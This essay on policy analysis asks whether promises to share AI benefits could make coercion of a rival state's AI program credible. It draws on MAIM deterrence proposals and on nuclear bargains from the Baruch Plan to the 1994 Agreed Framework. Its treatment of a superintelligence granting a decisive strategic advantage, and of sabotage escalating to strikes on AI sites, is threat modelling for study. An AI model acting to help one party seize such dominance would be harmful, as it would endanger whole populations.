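# Offering benefit-sharing guarantees while coercing a rival's AI program

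## What would a benefit-sharing guarantee add to coercion of an AI program?

A benefit-sharing guarantee is a commitment by one state to give another continuing access to advanced AI services, models, computing power or AI-derived income if the recipient accepts limits on its own AI program. The idea comes from the nuclear bargains of the 1950s and 1960s, in which nuclear powers offered help with civilian reactors to states that accepted limits on weapons. Writers on AI policy have revived it because they expect the most capable AI systems to matter as much for military power as nuclear weapons did, and some also expect states to threaten or sabotage one another's AI programs. No government has yet made such an offer in full.

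Suppose that a state's hackers corrupt a rival's training runs, the long computations that turn data and chips into a finished AI model. An envoy then says that her government attacked only because it fears superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, and that it will leave the rival alone once the rival stops trying to build it. The rival's leaders have to decide whether to believe her, knowing she would say the same thing if her government wanted to keep their country poor and weak. The data centers that might have produced a superintelligence also run the models that write the country's software and guard its networks. Oscar Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that because AI infrastructure is part of a country's economic and military strength, the victim may see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

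The rival would have some grounds for that darker reading. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says many US policymakers and think tanks treat the AI contest with China as zero-sum because they believe whoever first gets something like human-level general AI will use it for strategic gain.

### Threats and the assurances they need

Coercion means using threats or limited harm to make another state change its behaviour. Here, the coercer is the state applying the pressure, and the target is the state whose AI program is under pressure. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the classic account of coercion, the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished it from brute force. A state using brute force takes what it wants, while coercion works only if the target chooses to comply. Every threat therefore needs a matching assurance that the target will be spared if it complies. For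 example, a guard's threat to shoot an intruder who takes another step gives the intruder no reason to stop if he expects to be shot anyway. Threats and assurances can also undermine each other, which the political scientist Reid Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

The best-known scheme of threats in AI policy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that seeks dominance through AI, and they want to turn that expectation into an orderly system of deterrence. The measures start with espionage, since a state has to know what its rival is building. In Delaney's ordering, they then escalate to cyberattacks on training runs and data centers, deniable sabotage such as cutting fiber-optic cables, the assassination of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and finally nuclear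 weapons, which an attacker could use against AI sites or set off high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across a continent.

Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that this dynamic slows American AI by at least six months. He multiplies three guesses: a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence, a 60% chance that, if so, it will attack, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. These are his own judgements, and nobody has data that could check them.

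The saboteur fears a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, illustrated the idea with the Gulf War in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The war killed 292 people on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage, and might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces pre-emptively.

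Others doubt this. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed, and that dozens of warheads might survive. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no state gains hegemony at a single moment. If Aschenbrenner is right, a target that halts will depend on the coercer for its survival, and cheap AI services seem like poor compensation for that. On Mazarr's view, the target has more reason to fear a gradual decline in income and industry, which shared benefits could help offset.

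MAIM is only partly coercion. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, describe it as preemption, in which rivals disable a threatening project whatever its owner has decided. A state that could permanently destroy a rival's program would not need to offer any assurance. But the target can usually rebuild, or move its computers underground, and then the coercer again needs its consent. Hendrycks and Khoja also treat early, limited attacks as a way to tell the rival where the lines are. They reject the word "coercive", which Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had applied to such threats, and call sabotage self-defence against a bid for total power. That may be right, but a government acting in self-defence still needs the other side to stop, and the other side will want to know what happens to it afterwards.

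Hendrycks and Khoja also count it in MAIM's favour that sabotage can deter even when nobody can trace it. But deniability is a serious handicap for the assurance. A government that denies having corrupted a training run cannot credibly promise to stop corrupting them, and the target could not tell whether the promise had held, because its runs also fail for ordinary reasons. A coercer that wants its assurance to be believed has to admit at least part of what it is doing.

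### What the target weighs

A little algebra shows where benefits enter. Take as the starting point a target that keeps its program and suffers no attack. Let E be what it gives up in growth and defence by halting. Let S be the cost of later subjugation and s the added chance of it that comes from having halted. H is the harm that the coercer threatens; r is the chance that this harm arrives if the target carries on, and q the chance that it arrives even though the target has complied. B is the value of the promised benefits and b the chance that the coercer delivers them. Carrying on costs the target rH. Halting costs it E + sS + qH − bB. So it should halt when

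(r − q)H + bB > E + sS.

Rehman and colleagues, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object to MAIM on the grounds that halting would bring "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", since the target loses its program either way. In the notation above, H is then about equal to E + sS. Even if the target fully trusts the coercer to stop (q = 0), the condition simplifies to bB > (1 − r)H. Without benefits, the threat is never quite enough to make halting the better choice, because the target gives up some chance of success by halting.

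In a hypothetical case where the target thinks sabotage has a 70% chance of succeeding, the benefits it expects must be worth more than 30% of what it would lose by halting. If it also thinks the coercer has only a 50% chance of delivering, the promised package must be twice as large, or 60%. If it instead trusts the coercer to deliver but sees a 20% chance that the attacks will continue even if it halts, the figure is 50%. Larger benefits can make up for doubtful threats and promises, but the amount required rises quickly.

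The model leaves out a great deal, including national pride and the deaths that would make a missile strike worse than a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer Rehman and colleagues by arguing that graduated pressure can still be useful against a state that refuses to stop, because it makes the state spend on protection and steers it away from the riskiest methods. That is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but sabotage gives the rival no reason to agree to anything.

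Benefits enter the inequality explicitly as bB, a direct gain to the target, but they may also lower s, the target's estimate of its chance of later subjugation. That estimate will be high if the target thinks "they want us poor" and lower if it thinks "they are afraid of this technology." An offer of benefits helps the target judge which is true only if a state bent on containment would be less likely to make it. Suppose the target starts at even odds and thinks a frightened coercer would deliver valuable AI access 90% of the time, while one bent on containment would do so 30% of the time. Delivery then raises the target's probability that fear is the motive to 75%. An announcement alone would barely move it from 50%, since either kind of coercer could easily make one.

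### The terms, and three promises inside them

A benefit-sharing guarantee needs a definite demand. If the coercer objects to "advanced AI" in general, the target cannot know how to comply and will suspect that the list of forbidden things will grow. Mazarr, who thinks MAIM would be dangerously unstable, complains that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the threshold, meaning AI systems doing AI research without human involvement, with each generation building the next. A demand to forgo that and allow inspections would leave ordinary uses of AI alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances while its members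 keep access to current, safe applications. A narrow demand can provide much of the reassurance even before the coercer offers to share any benefits.

The benefits also have to last at least as long as the limits do, or the target gives up something lasting for something brief. Current proposals imply a long time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. A guarantee of that length would have to survive three American presidential elections, and its services would have to keep improving, because a package of 2026 models would be worth little by the mid-2030s.

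The coercer can make three promises in return, which discussions of AI deterrence often conflate. It can promise to stop the present pressure, not to attack or subjugate the target later, when the coercer may be far stronger, and to supply benefits. In the inequality above, these promises affect q, s and bB, respectively. A coercer might keep any one of them and break the others. For example, it could call off its hackers but deliver no benefits, or deliver medicines and software for a decade while preparing to dictate terms.

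Mazarr's alternative to MAIM contains versions of two of them. He wants the United States and China to commit formally not to preempt each other's AI progress, and he wants the United States to show restraint with new AI-based capabilities so that others do not think it means to subjugate them. He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. A coercer cannot make the first pledge unconditionally, because promising never to sabotage would remove its threat. It can promise only to refrain while the target complies, which leaves the target unsure who judges compliance.

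The promise of later restraint is the hardest to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards, when the usual international pressures no longer apply. He suggests one possibility, which is that developers could write into the AI's specification that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that the United States would constrain itself that much.

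He also gives a reason a state might show restraint without promising it. A state may be strong enough to win but decide that winning is not worth the lost trade or the remaining risk to its cities. Benefit-sharing could strengthen that reason if it left the two economies trading heavily with each other. It would not replace a promise of restraint, and a target that fears conquest will notice if the coercer talks only about prosperity.

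### Who has proposed joining benefits to pressure

Three writers floated versions of the bargain in 2024. Each had a different recipient in mind.

In a brief proposal, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should win the race first and, once its victory is clear, offer China and other adversaries noninterference in their affairs and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for nonproliferation and safety norms. He dismisses an early treaty on AI safety as fanciful, because a few months' lead could be decisive and either side could break out. The offer is meant partly to prevent desperate attempts by the losing side to sabotage Western projects. The American military would back the arrangement, as in his view it backed the nuclear one. In the next chapter, *The Project*, he has the United States develop a nonproliferation regime and enforce it if necessary.

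Aschenbrenner combines benefits with coercion and includes a promise of later restraint. The weakness of his offer is that he would make it when the target has the least power to hold the United States to it. He also doesn't say how much the target would receive or for how long. A Chinese official could also read the rest of the chapter, where he describes the Chinese Communist Party as a formidable adversary and insists that the United States must win. A reply, *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, disputes his premise that superintelligence will inevitably become a weapon that makes its country of origin an untouchable hegemon. It proposes that rival nations share the benefits of the most capable systems, and even some power over them.

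Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and keep non-members from undercutting them, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to advanced hardware and software.

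The pressure here is denial of supplies, which falls far short of sabotage, and the benefits go to states inside the coalition. A target outside it is denied supplies while it sees others benefit, which may tempt it to join if joining is possible. O'Keefe does not settle whether membership should be limited to democracies, and he concedes that if China builds its own chip industry, the scheme would be seriously weakened unless China joined. This concession is awkward because China's best route to an invitation would be to build the independent capacity that the export controls exist to prevent.

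Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came closest to proposing a full bargain in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagined a coalition of democracies that takes a clear lead in AI, slows its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, and uses AI to gain military superiority. The coalition also offers the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. In his scenario, the isolated adversaries eventually are better off taking the same bargain as everyone else, which is to stop competing and receive the benefits. Tegmark, a critic of racing to build such systems, notes that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call this strategy the "entente". The benefits on offer are large. Amodei later recalled in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he had foreseen enormous advances in biology, neuroscience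 and economic development. But an autocratic government may interpret "promoting democracy" as a plan to remove it, in which case offering more benefits, such as medicine, would not reassure it.

Since then Amodei has put more weight on the pressure. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, he called export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", as quoted in ChinaTalk's interview with him. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls AI models tools of national strategic consequence. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it presents cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies that use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. Anthropic likewise says that the task for America and its allies is largely to avoid making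 it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. None of this formally withdraws the 2024 offer, but a target judging American intentions would hear much more about being shut out than about sharing the benefits. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which steps that one nation regards as defensive look like aggression to another.

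Newer plans mostly bring the rival in as a partner. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Daniel Kokotajlo's "Plan A", a verified deal in which the United States and China both slow down and spread AI broadly. Because both accept limits, each relies less on trusting the other's generosity. Of these designs, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is the closest to a standing offer backed by a penalty. Nine founding countries would build the most advanced AI jointly and ban large training runs elsewhere in their territory. Non-members in good standing would receive equity and other benefits, while countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry most decisions alone.

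## What did the early nuclear bargains promise, and what did they buy?

Forethought's plan for a joint AI project closely resembles the first proposal for controlling atomic energy that the United States made to the United Nations, in June 1946. In both, an international body does the dangerous work itself, stops everyone else from doing it and distributes the peaceful benefits. Two later bargains, President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program of 1953 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, also promised to share the peaceful benefits but left the technology in national hands. The title of O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* echoes the name of Eisenhower's program.

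### The Baruch Plan

In *The Baruch Plan*, a speech to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch (1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would take charge of the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Governments and their citizens could do safer work under licence, including most atomic research, research reactors, radioactive tracers and "to some extent the production of power". The Authority would also lease denatured fuel, which is harder to turn into a bomb.

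Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless work was "not hard and fast", and he wanted the Authority to keep revising it. That made technical sense because the science was changing quickly, but a government weighing the offer couldn't tell how much of its industry the Authority would eventually take over.

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs late in the sequence. Nations would first agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. After that, bomb-making would stop, the United States would dispose of its stockpile, and the Authority would receive full information about production. A charter would divide the transition into stages, but Baruch gave no dates for them. He also made the American contribution subject to the country's constitutional processes, so Congress could have refused a step the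 president had promised.

Baruch was stricter about punishment. The UN Charter allows any of the five permanent members of the Security Council to veto enforcement, and he wanted no veto to protect a state that broke its atomic promises. He argued that punishment had to be quick because sharing the benefits would make cheating faster. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb. Once the Authority had built plants for peaceful purposes in several countries, a government that seized one might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Time reported that delegates warmly applauded the speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

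### Why Moscow refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal five days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled home that the proposal's main point was to ban making or using atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. This reversed the American order, because the United States would lose its bombs at the start. Moscow at first offered no system for checking that nobody built new ones.

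By October this was embarrassing the Soviets. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to their delegation, warned his superiors that their country seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin agreed to propose permanent inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Americans had their own reasons for refusing to go first. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, American conventional forces were demobilising rapidly while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe, so the United States would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Baruch had told the commission that before a country gives up a winning weapon, "it must have more than words to reassure it."

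The same principle applied to the Soviet Union, which had no bomb and would have to give up the chance to build one. A New Zealand parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand records the Soviet complaint that the plan "postponed everything essential" by making the bomb's elimination depend on slow and difficult conditions. Meanwhile, the United States would still have its weapons and its knowledge of how to make more. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that the plan was designed to preserve the American monopoly.

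Moscow also objected to the Authority itself. Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reported in March 1947 that Gromyko argued unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, and that international management would end with countries dividing the profits according to their shares. He insisted that only the Security Council could punish violators. He had reason to worry, because at the end of 1946 ten of the commission's members had supported the report containing the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In a body without vetoes, Moscow could expect to face roughly that majority whenever it asked for a licence or was accused of cheating.

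A simpler explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He had ordered a crash program in August 1945, ten months before their offer. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. In a similar reading of the archive, the Wilson Center says that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to their negotiating position, but that this doesn't show they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

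Gromyko was recalling this long afterwards, and nobody offered Stalin a better deal that would have tested his account. The actual deal was poor enough that even a more trusting government might have refused it. The United States was making no explicit threat to attack the Soviet program, so the threatened harm, H in the previous section's notation, gave little reason to accept. The benefits, bB, had to outweigh E + sS by themselves. The Soviet Union would have received a licence for laboratories and perhaps some electricity, though no reactor had yet generated any, in exchange for accepting an indefinite period in which a rival had atomic bombs and it did not.

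This makes the Baruch Plan the closest precedent for an offer to a great-power rival, and it is a discouraging one. It is weaker evidence about what generous benefits could do, because the benefits it offered were small and speculative, whereas AI services already have paying customers. However large the benefits, the two sides would still disagree over who should disarm first. A coercer that kept its most advanced AI program running while the target shut down its own would be repeating the American position of 1946.

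### Atoms for Peace

By December 1953 the Soviet Union had tested several atomic devices, including at least one with thermonuclear reactions. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly that the American monopoly had ended several years earlier and that the knowledge would eventually spread to other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed a much smaller plan than Baruch had.

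Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear material jointly contribute uranium and fissionable material, which can sustain a chain reaction, to a new international agency. The agency would guard this stock and allocate it for medicine, agriculture and electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". He expected the first contributions to be small. He thought the plan's great virtue was that governments could begin without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system, the issue over which earlier talks had failed. He also hoped that the donations would begin to reduce the material available for bombs.

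In its original form, Atoms for Peace was closer to a gift than a bargain. Eisenhower named the Soviet Union as a necessary partner, but as a fellow donor. The main beneficiaries would be countries that had no nuclear industry, and he did not ask them to renounce nuclear weapons in return, a condition that was added later.

The Soviet Union reacted sceptically but joined the negotiations because it saw a chance for political influence and scientific exchange, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps members use nuclear technology and applies safeguards, which are inspections and accounting that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union had supported India and other developing countries that opposed safeguards.

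The Soviet Union, which would not accept benefits from an American-led authority, was thus willing to help run an agency that gave them to others. This shared role was much less threatening because it required neither superpower to stop anything. But it also made conditions harder to enforce, because the two suppliers were competing for the friendship of the same countries and each had a reason to ask less of them than the other did.

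The IAEA never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described. Most help went directly from one government to another, while the agency developed a technical cooperation program that provides training, equipment and expert advice. Many of its projects deal with cancer treatment, crops or water rather than reactors.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanged

The NPT, which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970, finally tied help with peaceful nuclear technology to renouncing nuclear weapons. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the full text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other state could join only as a country without nuclear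 weapons.

| Article | Who makes the promise | The promise | Timetable or amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | States without nuclear weapons | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, or seek help in making them | Applies in full on joining |
| III | States without nuclear weapons | To accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material | Sets deadlines for starting talks and for bringing the safeguards agreement into force |
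| IV | All members, especially those able to help | To facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses | None |
| VI | All members, though it matters most for the five with weapons | To "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament | "At an early date", with no deadline |

Article IV also recognises an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided a state respects the ban on weapons. This is a stronger promise than the licences of 1946, because no international authority can take the right away. The promise of help is far less definite. The treaty did not guarantee a state that joined in 1970 any particular supplier, reactor or sum of money, so a government that wanted help still had to find another government willing to provide it.

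The promise not to build weapons is much easier to check than the promise to disarm. Building a bomb breaks Article II, and inspectors have some chance of finding the evidence. Under Article VI, a nuclear power can keep its arsenal for decades while claiming that it has negotiated in good faith. The states without weapons therefore gave up something definite in return for technical help that suppliers could vary and disarmament that the nuclear powers could postpone. They also received promises of restraint from one another, which were probably worth more to many of them than the technology, because even a state that would never have built a bomb gains if its neighbour agrees not to.

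Article V promised in more detail that members without nuclear weapons would share in the "potential benefits" of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then imagined using to dig canals or release underground gas. These members would pay as little as possible for the explosive devices and nothing for the cost of research. Interest in the idea faded, so the promise became worthless even though no one broke it.

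Members can leave the treaty on three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised their "supreme interests", as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. They would keep whatever their scientists had learned from foreign help. The exit clause protects a member that no longer trusts the bargain, but it also means suppliers can't assume a member's restraint is permanent.

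No article of the NPT contains a pledge not to attack members that comply. The preamble only recalls the general duty under the UN Charter to refrain from the threat or use of force. Of the three promises that a coercer could make in an AI bargain, the NPT clearly contains only the promise to supply benefits. Article VI, on disarmament, is a weak version of the promise of later restraint, since disarmed nuclear powers would be less able to dominate anyone.

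### Did the benefits restrain anyone?

A civilian nuclear program can make a weapons program easier. It trains physicists and engineers, teaches them to handle radioactive material, and may supply a reactor whose used fuel contains plutonium. The clearest case is India, whose 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the NPT, but the reactor came from aid offered in the 1950s, before the treaty existed.

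*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested whether this was a general pattern by statistically comparing countries that received civilian nuclear help with those that did not. The data covered over 2,000 deals between pairs of countries, all signed in the second half of the twentieth century. Recipients were more likely to begin weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats. This held even for help that suppliers had thought innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research and power reactors.

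If he is right, civilian help did the opposite of what the bargain intended. The role of security threats is a particular problem for AI, because a state whose program is being sabotaged faces a security threat by definition. On this evidence, civilian help is most likely to advance the forbidden program in that kind of state.

The finding has critics, and Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated it with Fuhrmann in the same journal, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The most serious difficulty with any study of this kind is that a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a research reactor first, so the ambition could produce the agreement instead of the other way round. Adjusting for a country's wealth or history of conflict doesn't solve this, because statisticians can't adjust for a plan that its leaders have hidden.

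Suppliers also choose their customers. Using the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that governments gave nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to befriend the enemies of their enemies, and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, he similarly expected alliances and shared enemies to encourage nuclear trade and military conflict to discourage it.

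These motives could distort the comparison in either direction. A state that shares an enemy with the supplier is often in a dangerous region and may want a bomb for that reason, which would make the help look more harmful than it was. An ally may need a bomb less because the supplier already protects it, which would hide some of the harm. The correlation alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

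Suppliers gave little of this help in exchange for restraint. The Rising Powers Initiative, summarising Fuhrmann's later book *Atomic Assistance*, describes nuclear aid as a tool of economic statecraft that suppliers used to pursue better relations, weaker adversaries and favourable access to oil. Its cases include American help to Iran under the Shah, Soviet help to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq between 1975 and 1981. A supplier that sells reactors to secure its oil will be slow to cut off the buyer over a suspicious laboratory. The record is therefore mostly evidence of what happens when states spread a technology for their own strategic reasons. It is weaker evidence about benefits that a supplier would withhold unless the recipient kept to agreed limits.

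American nuclear cooperation with India, another of the book's cases, shows the same problem with a state outside the NPT. India had tested weapons in 1974 and 1998, yet from 2001 to 2008 the United States worked out a nuclear partnership with it. Washington had strategic reasons, but any state that had given up weapons partly to get civilian technology could see a non-member obtaining both. In the previous section's inequality, B should therefore count only the benefits the target would not get without halting. If a country can buy the same AI services without accepting limits, guaranteeing their supply adds almost nothing to the case for halting.

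Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), introducing a collection of research on nuclear weapons, report Brown and Kaplow's finding that technical cooperation from the IAEA, which runs the inspections, also increases the probability of proliferation. Alliance politics cannot easily explain this result, because the agency is less tied to alliances. The result may still partly reflect intention, since members propose the projects they want, and a government with military plans would have reason to propose projects that serve them.

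Both findings concern how likely proliferation is, and most recipients never built a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in every 100 states with little foreign help begin a weapons program, compared with 6 in every 100 with a great deal of help. The help would have tripled the risk, but 94 of the 100 well-supplied states would still have abstained. A supplier might accept that risk if the promise of help had persuaded many states to join the treaty and open their plants to inspection. Measuring what happened after the help arrived cannot settle whether the promise had that effect, because any persuasion would have come earlier.

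For a coercer in AI, the form of the benefit matters. Training a target's engineers and giving it powerful general-purpose equipment would resemble the help that worried Fuhrmann. The target would learn far less about building the next model from a finished medicine that AI had helped to discover.

### Protection and pressure

Another explanation for why so many capable states stayed without nuclear weapons is that allies protected them and superpowers pressured them. Bleek and Lorber, whose work Gartzke and Kroenig also summarise, found evidence that security guarantees reduce a recipient's incentive to develop its own nuclear weapons. This makes sense, because a government that wants a bomb for fear of invasion is unlikely to forgo one in exchange for a power station, but an ally's promise to defend it addresses that fear directly.

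South Korea shows how protection, pressure and benefits could work together. In the mid-1970s its government was exploring nuclear weapons and arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger financing for South Korea's civilian reactors and the wider security relationship. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975, cancelled the plant in 1976, and then built a large nuclear power industry with foreign technology. The reactors gave Washington leverage and made South Korea more willing to settle for a civilian program. But the country also depended on the United States for its defence against North Korea, and reactor loans alone would probably not have been enough.

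The Soviet Union had even more control over its allies in Eastern Europe, which could hardly have built bombs against its wishes. In such cases the benefits may have made compliance more comfortable without being the reason states complied.

Security guarantees probably did more than civilian nuclear technology to dissuade states that seriously considered building a bomb. A guarantee addresses the motive for building one, while civilian help does not and may add to the means. The two effects are hard to separate because protectors also tended to be suppliers, so the same country often received both. But nothing in the evidence suggests that civilian technology could have replaced a guarantee for a state that feared attack.

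This makes a similar bargain over AI less promising. The United States could protect South Korea because the danger came from someone else. When the coercer is itself the source of the danger, it can't offer that kind of protection and can only promise its own restraint.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the strongest example of a state choosing access over independence. In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the UAE committed not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. Reprocessing extracts plutonium. A country that does neither has to buy its fuel abroad, but it would also find it much harder to turn its power program into a weapons program.

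The UAE's promise went well beyond the NPT. Article IV does not mention enrichment, and governments disagree about whether the "inalienable right" includes it; Iran insists that it does. The UAE set that argument aside and accepted a binding limit on enrichment in exchange for cooperation with the United States, at a time when its neighbours' nuclear ambitions worried suppliers. American officials called the agreement a gold standard for later ones.

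The UAE ordered four large reactors from a consortium led by South Korea's national power company, whose industry had grown up after Seoul gave up the French plant. The fourth began commercial operation in 2024, and together they can supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The UAE received a specific and valuable benefit, and it has kept to the limit. It also protected itself against being the only country to make such a concession, since it could ask to reopen its terms if the United States later gave another non-nuclear state in the Middle East more favourable ones.

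An AI guarantee could include the same clause. A target might accept limits on training more readily if it knew that the coercer couldn't quietly offer a neighbour a better deal. The UAE example also shows that a government can consider it reasonable to rely on foreign suppliers if that gets it a technology sooner and with less suspicion.

But the UAE gave up unusually little by forgoing enrichment. It had no enrichment plants to close and no national program whose engineers would lose their work, and it had already announced the policy in 2008, before the agreement. It also had friendly relations with the United States, which had military forces in the country, and no one was sabotaging its laboratories. The agreement shows that a willing customer may accept lasting limits in return for reliable access, but it is not good evidence that a rival would do the same after spending heavily on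 its own industry.

The same qualification applies to most of the NPT's roughly 190 members. They joined without anyone attacking a nuclear program, and many had no program to give up. For a country with neither the money nor the intention to build a bomb, E in the earlier inequality was close to zero. Its neighbours' promises might also make it safer, so even a vague offer of technical help was enough to make joining worthwhile. By contrast, a state with advanced AI laboratories would have to close or restrict them at the demand of the government that had been damaging them.

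## What happened when states under threat were offered benefits?

North Korea, Libya and Iran each faced that kind of demand over a nuclear program, and the governments pressuring them also offered benefits. All three states accepted an offer at some point, but none of the bargains lasted on its original terms.

Iraq is a useful comparison because its attacker offered it nothing. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make plutonium for a bomb. Twelve days later all 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The Council strongly condemned the attack and called on Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats. It recognised Iraq's "inalienable sovereign right" to develop peaceful nuclear technology and considered Iraq entitled to redress.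 Israel did not pay for the reactor or promise not to attack a new one. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that the attack turned a hesitant Iraqi effort into a larger, secret weapons program.

### North Korea: oil and reactors for a freeze

In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the decision. The following spring it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for roughly five bombs, if extracted. The Clinton administration sought UN sanctions and, as GlobalSecurity's *1994 Agreed Framework* recounts, seriously considered using force. In June 1994 former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, and the crisis eased when Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, offered to freeze the program while the two governments talked.

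American and North Korean negotiators signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva in October 1994. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite-moderated reactors, a type well suited to making plutonium. The United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* describes as less useful for obtaining weapons-grade material. Until the first was ready, the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil for heating and electricity. The table compares the steps set out in the agreement's full text (*Agreed Framework* (1994), "The World and Japan" Database) with what the two sides did.

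| When | American side | North Korean side | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Assure North Korea that the reactors and fuel will come | Freeze the old reactors under IAEA monitoring | The freeze began on time |
| Within three months | Begin oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year; reduce barriers to trade | Reduce barriers to trade | Oil began in January 1995 but often came late; Washington kept most trade barriers until 2000 |
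| Within six months | Make "best efforts" to conclude a supply contract | Resume routine inspections of plants outside the freeze once the contract exists | The two sides concluded the contract in December 1995, about eight months late |
| When a significant part of the new reactors is complete | Deliver key nuclear components afterwards | Comply fully with inspections, including checks on past plutonium production | Never reached |
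| On completion, with a target date of 2003 | Hand over about 2,000 megawatts of capacity | Finish dismantling the old reactors | Never reached |

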